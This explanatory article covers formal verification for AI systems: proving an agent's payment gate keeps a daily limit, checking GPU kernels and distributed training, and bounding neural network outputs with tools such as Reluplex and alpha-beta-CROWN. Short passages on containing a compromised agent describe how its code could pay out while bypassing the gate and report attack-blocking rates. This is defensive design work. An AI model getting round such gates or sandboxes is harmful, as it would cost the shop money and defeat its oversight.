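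The analysis can't check whether a sensible-looking policy is the one the shop wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", followed by a policy that tests `amount < 500` and so refuses a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but one that allowed refunds above the limit would not be.

The gate also checks only the calls that go through it. If the compartment for the agent's code has internet access and a copy of the payment password, the code can pay people without going through the gate.

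### A daily limit that two payments break

Suppose the shop wants the agent to pay out at most 100 a day. The proof must then show that no sequence of permitted calls in one day pays out more than 100. The policy above fails this test because it permits any single payment of up to 100, so the agent could make two payments of 60 in a day and pay out 120.

A lower limit per payment doesn't solve the problem. A rule that checks each call alone gives the same answer to the same request every time, so if it permits one payment of 10, it also permits eleven, totaling 110. Repeating any permitted payment *a*, however small, more than 100/*a* times pushes the total over 100. The only rule of this kind that satisfies the property is one that refuses every payment.

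The gate therefore has to keep a running total:

```
spent = 0                              // reset at midnight
on a request to pay amount:
    if 0 < amount and amount <= 100 - spent:
        spent = spent + amount
        permit
    else:
        refuse
```

The invariant is that `spent` equals the day's permitted total and is between 0 and 100. It holds at midnight. When the gate permits a payment, the condition guarantees that the new total is at most 100, and a refusal changes nothing. The invariant therefore holds after any number of calls. In the example, the first payment of 60 leaves 40, so the gate refuses the second.

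Small changes can break this proof. Without `0 < amount`, a request to pay −50 after the first 60 would reduce `spent` to 10, and the gate would then permit another 90. If the programmer wrote `spent + amount <= 100` with 32-bit integers, a request for 2,147,483,647 would pass after the first 60, because the sum wraps around to a negative number. Two simultaneous requests for 60 could also both pass if each reads `spent` as 0 before either updates it, so the check and the update must happen as one indivisible step.

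Cedar can't keep the running total itself, but AgentCore lets customers run their own code before or after each tool call, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). The shop could keep the total in that code, but Cedar Analysis wouldn't cover it, so the code would need its own proof.

Researchers have also built gates that keep track of earlier calls. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) turn rules about sequences of calls into small state machines with counters. For example, a rule can limit how many times the agent calls the refund tool in one session.

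Other rules depend on the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an AI model write a policy for each such request before the agent reads any outside data. For the refund, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, then permits a payment only if the recipient and amount match one of them. In tests where an attacker fully controlled the agent, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on another with longer tasks. Normal agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them.

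The policy permits the remaining attacks, so they succeed even if the gate enforces it perfectly. A daily limit is much better suited to proof because a person can write it once and check it.

### Compilers and GPU kernels

Frameworks such as PyTorch describe a network as a series of operations like matrix multiplication. Compilers and programmers turn these operations into GPU kernels, small programs that run in thousands of parallel threads on a graphics processor. GPU kernels are unrelated to operating system kernels. Developers keep rewriting GPU kernels to make them faster, increasingly with AI.

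Faults in this software often produce wrong numbers without any error message. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks gave incorrect results without a crash. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares versions of the same AI models in two popular libraries, Transformers and vLLM. Its tool detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems that developers confirmed. The tool proves some steps of the comparison but only tests others on random inputs.

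A fast GPU kernel has an unusually clear specification, which is that it must compute the same thing as a slow, simple version. Take softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. For two scores:

```
simple:  y[i] = e^x[i] / (e^x[0] + e^x[1])
fast:    y[i] = e^(x[i]-m) / (e^(x[0]-m) + e^(x[1]-m))
         where m is the larger of x[0] and x[1]
```

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second fraction by *e*^*m* gives the first, so the two are equal. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) automates this argument with a tool called Volta, which runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers and then decides whether the resulting formulas are equal. Volta took under three minutes on every benchmark, but it requires array sizes to be fixed in advance.

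Volta's proof that the two programs are equivalent applies to exact real numbers, but their floating-point results can differ. If both scores are 100, *e*^100 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the simple version divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number", while the fast version returns 0.5.

Threads can also interfere with each other. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix multiplication that lacks a barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other. Without it, one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. The program can still pass every test, because the reads may happen to finish first on a particular GPU.

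LARK uses AI agents to write Lean proofs that a GPU kernel has no such races and matches its PyTorch version. With Claude Opus 5.5, it verified all five of the harder kernels in a benchmark and rejected all 42 programs in which the researchers had planted a fault. It also verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used software. It rejected the tenth for a race that was harmless because the program discards the value it reads.

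Like Volta, LARK assumes exact arithmetic, and its theorem doesn't rule out writes outside the memory the program is supposed to use. The theorems are also about adapted versions of the kernels, and nine of the ten adapted kernels differed in meaning from the originals, for instance by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The proofs also take a lot of computation, with the five harder kernels averaging about 107 million input tokens each.

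The earlier system *ProofWright* (2025) proved that 74% of the AI-written kernels in another benchmark had no memory errors or races, taking about three minutes per kernel. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) argues that ProofWright's equivalence proofs rely on an AI model to translate the program into Rocq, so a proof may apply to an incorrect translation. The paper's method uses a fixed specification instead. It also reasons directly about floating-point values, which fills the largest gap in Volta and LARK.

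### Distributed computation and training

Large networks run on many devices at once. Suppose a network has to compute 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 on two devices. One device computes 3 and the other computes 8. An operation called an all-reduce then adds these results and gives both devices the sum, 11. If the programmer forgets the all-reduce, the program keeps running with 3 on one device and 8 on the other. If the all-reduce runs twice, the program keeps running with 22 on both.

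*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that rewrites a model's single-device and distributed computations with rules that preserve meaning, to try to show that their outputs match. Scalify caught 17 of 19 recreated real bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's frameworks. Of the 19, four were missing all-reduces, which combine results across devices, and four were redundant all-reduces. Checking the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 2 minutes 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core computer. The result depends on the rewriting rules being correct, and the team tested Scalify only on running networks, not on training them.

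*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does cover training. It verified the plans for distributing the training of Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Zulkifli and colleagues report that this approach can take days for the largest networks.

Proofs about distribution leave out most of what can go wrong in training. Plumbline, a testing system that Amazon uses, found 61 problems in three training frameworks and five AI models in September and October 2026. Thirty-two were silent. In one, a redundant all-reduce made the gradients of some weights eight times too large; gradients are the numbers that guide how training changes the weights. In another, loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of some of its matrices. The matrices were square, so no size check failed. The loss, which measures the network's errors, started at 17.08 instead of 1.48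 but still fell as training continued.

The problems closest to what the equivalence proofs cover involved layers that broke when developers distributed them, packed several documents together or switched GPU kernels. These made up only 14 of the 61 problems and 6 of the 32 silent ones. Most of the others arose in preparing data, updating weights, or saving and loading the network. Wen and colleagues point out that comparing two versions from the same framework can miss a mistake in the code they share, so Plumbline uses the AI model's official release as its reference.

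For most training code, good tests currently look more useful than proofs. Some of these tests are exact. For example, Plumbline trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, exports the network and checks that every weight is unchanged. Even perfect training code can't guarantee that the AI model behaves well, since that also depends on what the model learns from the data.

### Combining the proofs

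To prove that no more than 100 leaves the shop's account each day, the parts have to support each other's assumptions:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The hardware works and the configuration is right | Only the gate can reach the payment service |
| Database | Its disks keep what they store | The gate's total survives a restart |
| Gate | Its total survives a restart | It permits at most 100 a day |
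| Payment service | Every request comes from the gate | It pays each permitted request at most once, in the permitted amount |

Other parts guarantee the assumptions about the gate's total and the source of payment requests. No part guarantees the assumptions about the hardware, the disks and the configuration, so the shop has to test those. If they hold, the limit holds whatever the AI model does.

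Now suppose the payment service guarantees only that it pays each request at least once, because it retries when it gets no reply. The gate permits one payment of 60, the service pays it twice, and 120 leaves the account. Each part provably meets its own specification, but the combined proof fails because no part guarantees that each request is paid at most once. The shop can prevent this by numbering the requests and having the service ignore repeats. Differences in units are harder to spot. If the gate ignores currencies, it counts 60 pounds the same as 60 dollars.

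People are more likely to miss a gap between proofs when they prove the parts in different tools. Amazon's team proved the Isolation Engine's locks correct with Iris and Verus, and most of the rest in Isabelle. Someone then has to check that the property proved about a lock is the one the other proofs assume. *Rust-based Drivers & Verified Rust Applications on seL4* (VanVossen, 2025) describes a way to reduce this risk. A tool called HAMR takes a description of the whole system, including the components' contracts, and generates the code that connects the components.

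Developers can also check assumptions while the system runs. Xiao and colleagues write their rules as contracts that state separately what the agent must do and what its surroundings must provide, so the monitor can report whether the agent or its surroundings broke the contract.

### What to verify first

A shop with a limited budget should start where a fault would do the most damage and where the code is small, stable and easy to specify:

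| Priority | Part | Damage from a fault | Size and stability | Specification | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment gate | Direct loss of money | Very small, rarely changes | One sentence | Prove it |
| 2 | Isolation | Code bypasses the gate | Thousands of lines, fairly stable | Clear | Use a verified product and check its configuration |
| 3 | File readers and encryption | Attackers get in or read messages | Medium, fairly stable | Clear for encryption and memory safety | Use verified libraries |
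| 4 | GPU kernels and distribution | Wrong answers | Small pieces, change often | Clear, except for rounding | Run automatic checkers and test the rounding |
| 5 | Training code | A worse AI model | Large, changes constantly | Clear only in places | Test against an independent reference |

A failure of isolation could do more damage than a failure of the gate, but few shops could verify a hypervisor themselves. They can buy one that is already verified, whereas nobody else will prove their payment rule for them. The table leaves out the program that passes text between the AI model and its tools, because that program can go unverified as long as it can reach the payment service only through the gate.

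A company that trains AI models for other people should move the last two rows up, because one silent error there can affect every customer.

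## Verifying the neural network itself

Proving that a neural network's code is correct does not show that the network's answers are right. A proof that a GPU kernel multiplies matrices correctly holds whatever numbers the matrices contain, but everything the network has learned is in those numbers, its weights. Depending on the weights, the same verified code can recognise stop signs or label every one as a speed limit sign.

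It is still possible to prove things about a particular network, because after training it is a fixed mathematical function. The usual theorem has this form:

```
for every input x in the region R:
    the output for x stays within the bounds B
```

An image classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. The property most commonly verified for it is robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image never change the label. Suppose the image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, and each value may change by at most one brightness step. This allows about 10^1,465 different images, which is too many to test.

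### Bounding a small network by hand

Many networks alternate between weighted sums and an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here is a tiny one:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)
y  = h2 - h1
```

Suppose `x1` is between 0.9 and 1.1, `x2` is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the goal is to prove that `y` is above 0.7. The simplest method is the interval arithmetic that Astrée applies to programs:

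```
x1 - x2  is in [0.9 - 0.6, 1.1 - 0.4] = [0.3, 0.7],  and so is h1
x1 + x2  is in [0.9 + 0.4, 1.1 + 0.6] = [1.3, 1.7],  and so is h2
y        is in [1.3 - 0.7, 1.7 - 0.3] = [0.6, 1.4]
```

The property is true, but this doesn't prove it. Neither sum can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and `y` equals (`x1` + `x2`) − (`x1` − `x2`), or 2·`x2`, which is between 0.8 and 1.2. The intervals allow 0.6 only because they let `x1` be 0.9 in one sum and 1.1 in the other.

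One remedy is to split the region. Cutting `x1`'s range into two equal pieces gives a lower bound of exactly 0.7, which is not quite enough, but cutting it into four gives 0.75 on each piece, which proves the property. Cutting `x2`'s range never helps, because the piece that starts at 0.4 still has a lower bound of 0.6, however narrow it is. A verifier therefore has to choose its cuts well. Even with good cuts, this method suits networks with only a few inputs, since halving the range of every colour value in the small image above would produce 2^3,072 pieces.

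The other remedy is to keep a linear formula for each value instead of two numbers. In the example this gives 2·`x2` directly, but only because both ReLUs were certain to leave their inputs alone. Now let `x1` be between 0.4 and 0.8 instead. Then `x1 - x2` is between −0.2 and 0.4, and the first ReLU sometimes returns zero. Over that range its graph never rises above the straight line from 0 at −0.2 to 0.4 at 0.4, so:

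```
h1 <= 2/3 * (x1 - x2 + 0.2)
y  >= (x1 + x2) - 2/3 * (x1 - x2 + 0.2)
    = 1/3 * x1  +  5/3 * x2  -  0.133
```

The linear bound is smallest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals 0.667. This is much better than the 0.4 that interval arithmetic gives, but still just short of 0.7. The true minimum is 0.8.

### Reluplex and branch and bound

Splitting the undecided ReLU into its two cases closes the gap. If `x1` is at least `x2`, then `y` is 2·`x2`, which is at least 0.8. Otherwise `h1` is zero and `y` is `x1 + x2`, which is also at least 0.8. With enough such splits, a verifier can settle any question of this kind about a ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 cases, about 10^90.

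In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed how to avoid most of these cases. Their method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU equations and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when the repairs fail, so many ReLUs never need splitting. But the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

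Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, whereas earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20. The networks take the courses and speeds of two aircraft and advise whether to turn. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and that it is never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Theorems like these are unusually useful because a region of inputs corresponds to a set of real situations, and the proof covers all of them.

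Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines splitting with bounds that are quick to compute. The verifier first computes linear bounds for the whole region. If they don't prove the property, it splits a ReLU or an input range, computes new bounds for each part, and continues only with the parts that are still unproved. It usually also searches for a counterexample.

In α,β-CROWN, the best-known of these tools, α stands for adjustable slopes. An undecided ReLU with input *z* always returns at least α*z*, for any α from 0 to 1. In the last example, α = 0 shows only that `y` is at most 1.4, while α = 1 gives the exact maximum, 1.2. The β stands for further adjustable numbers, which the tool uses to account for each split, such as "`x1` is at least `x2`", when it calculates the bounds. Graphics processors can handle many of the parts created by these splits at once. MathWorks'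 *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the tool from MATLAB, which has supported it since release R2026a.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition between such verifiers. For each problem, the tool must prove a given property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit, often two minutes or less. In 2025, the main track had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 13 tools and 24 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

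α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers had built it in two months with Claude Code, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong.

The difficulty varied a lot between sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
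| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

ACAS Xu is now easy to verify. Some of its problems originally took days, but in 2026 three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Larger networks generally take more computation to verify, though the size of the region and the type of network matter too. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The percentages are also a poor guide to typical images, because the people who set the problems for the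 transformers and the TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 classifiers had removed many easy ones.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. One network trained this way classified 84% of the test images correctly in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For 66% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer would stay correct under every change of up to two brightness steps. A similar network classified 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove this for changes of up to eight steps on 35%. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 95% accuracy but come with no such guarantee.

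The verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate gave 955 such answers, largely because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it, but a false claim of proof usually comes to light only if another tool finds a real counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT's perfect score is weak evidence, because most problems with known counterexamples had been filtered out of that set, which made it unlikely to expose a mistake, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. It would be better if verifiers produced proofs that a small program could check, as Lean's users do. Ladner and colleagues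 call this a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now, calling a network "verified" usually means trusting the output of a large and complicated program.

### Real numbers and the network that runs

Like Volta's proofs about GPU kernels, most proofs about networks assume exact real numbers. The running network uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

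Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can compute correct bounds for a network in exact real-number arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed network, which rounds its calculations. Every verifier they tested failed on networks they had designed to exploit this difference. In a network nobody has tampered with, the differences are normally tiny, so a proof with a comfortable margin will probably still hold. A buyer who gets a network from an untrusted source can't rely on that. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, as a possible solution.

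Rounding also used to make the competition's results ambiguous. A counterexample could slightly violate the problem's constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the constraints exactly.

### Properties that nobody can write down

An engineer can put the inputs of ACAS Xu into a formula, but a camera's inputs are pixels, and no formula picks out the images that contain a pedestrian. A robustness property only requires the network to give the same answer when the pixels of particular photographs change slightly, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian in a new pose. It also doesn't ensure that the answers are correct, since a network that answered "pedestrian" for every image would satisfy it.

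Researchers have tried to get closer to the intended property by adding a second network that generates images. In one set of competition problems, this generator produces a camera image from five numbers, one giving the distance to a vehicle ahead and four controlling the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier tries to prove that the estimate is close to the input distance. Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce from the range of inputs checked, but real streets may look different.

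Text needs a similar substitute. The safeNLP problems concern small classifiers for chatbots, one of which detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains them all, and it stands in for "everything that means the same". α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. A paraphrase that nobody thought of may also lie outside the box. Even this substitute needs examples that people have classified, and there is still no formula for a "harmful" answer.

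### Transformers and language models

The transformers in the competition are thousands of times smaller than the language models people use. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words influence the current one. Previous researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same word when the numbers representing the words changed slightly. They succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other.

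The largest changes they allowed were only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word. The region around a sentence therefore contained no other sentence, so the results do not cover reworded prompts. For the deeper layers, the team estimated part of the error by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor, so those results are not strict proofs. The next larger GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, took about 45 minutes per input.

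In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate a network is across all inputs instead of a small region. They trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so one way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all of them. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%, and each proof took about 2^47 arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the list multiplies the computation by 64, so the method soon becomes impractical.

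A shorter proof needs some understanding of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that their networks give more attention weight to larger numbers and copy the number with the most weight. Because attention computes a weighted average, if a network is right when the remaining places all hold one smaller number, and right when they all hold another, it is also right when they hold a mixture of the two. It is therefore enough to check lists with at most three different numbers. This took about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer than checking every list, and the proven lower bound on accuracy averaged 95.3%.

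Even shorter proofs, which needed about 2^21 operations, replaced parts of the network with simpler approximations. The best of them proved only that accuracy was at least about 70%, although the networks were as accurate as before. Each approximation introduces a small error, and a proof that doesn't establish how the errors combine has to assume the worst case. In one instance, the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. These errors can grow with every additional layer, which is a bad sign for large AI models.

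Later work has not solved this problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations of a network, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) notes that people had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task, and proposes deriving the proof automatically from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's internal values as combinations of simpler features. The procedure works in principle, but current crosscoders leave errors too large to prove anything useful about a whole language model. The main experiments used a language model with just 33 million parameters that writes short stories.

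Other researchers are turning to simpler models or weaker guarantees. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for correspondences between transformers and weighted automata, which are simple state machines with numbers on their transitions and are much easier to analyse. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability of rare unsafe behaviour rather than prove that it never happens, which seems more realistic for a system that picks its words partly at random.
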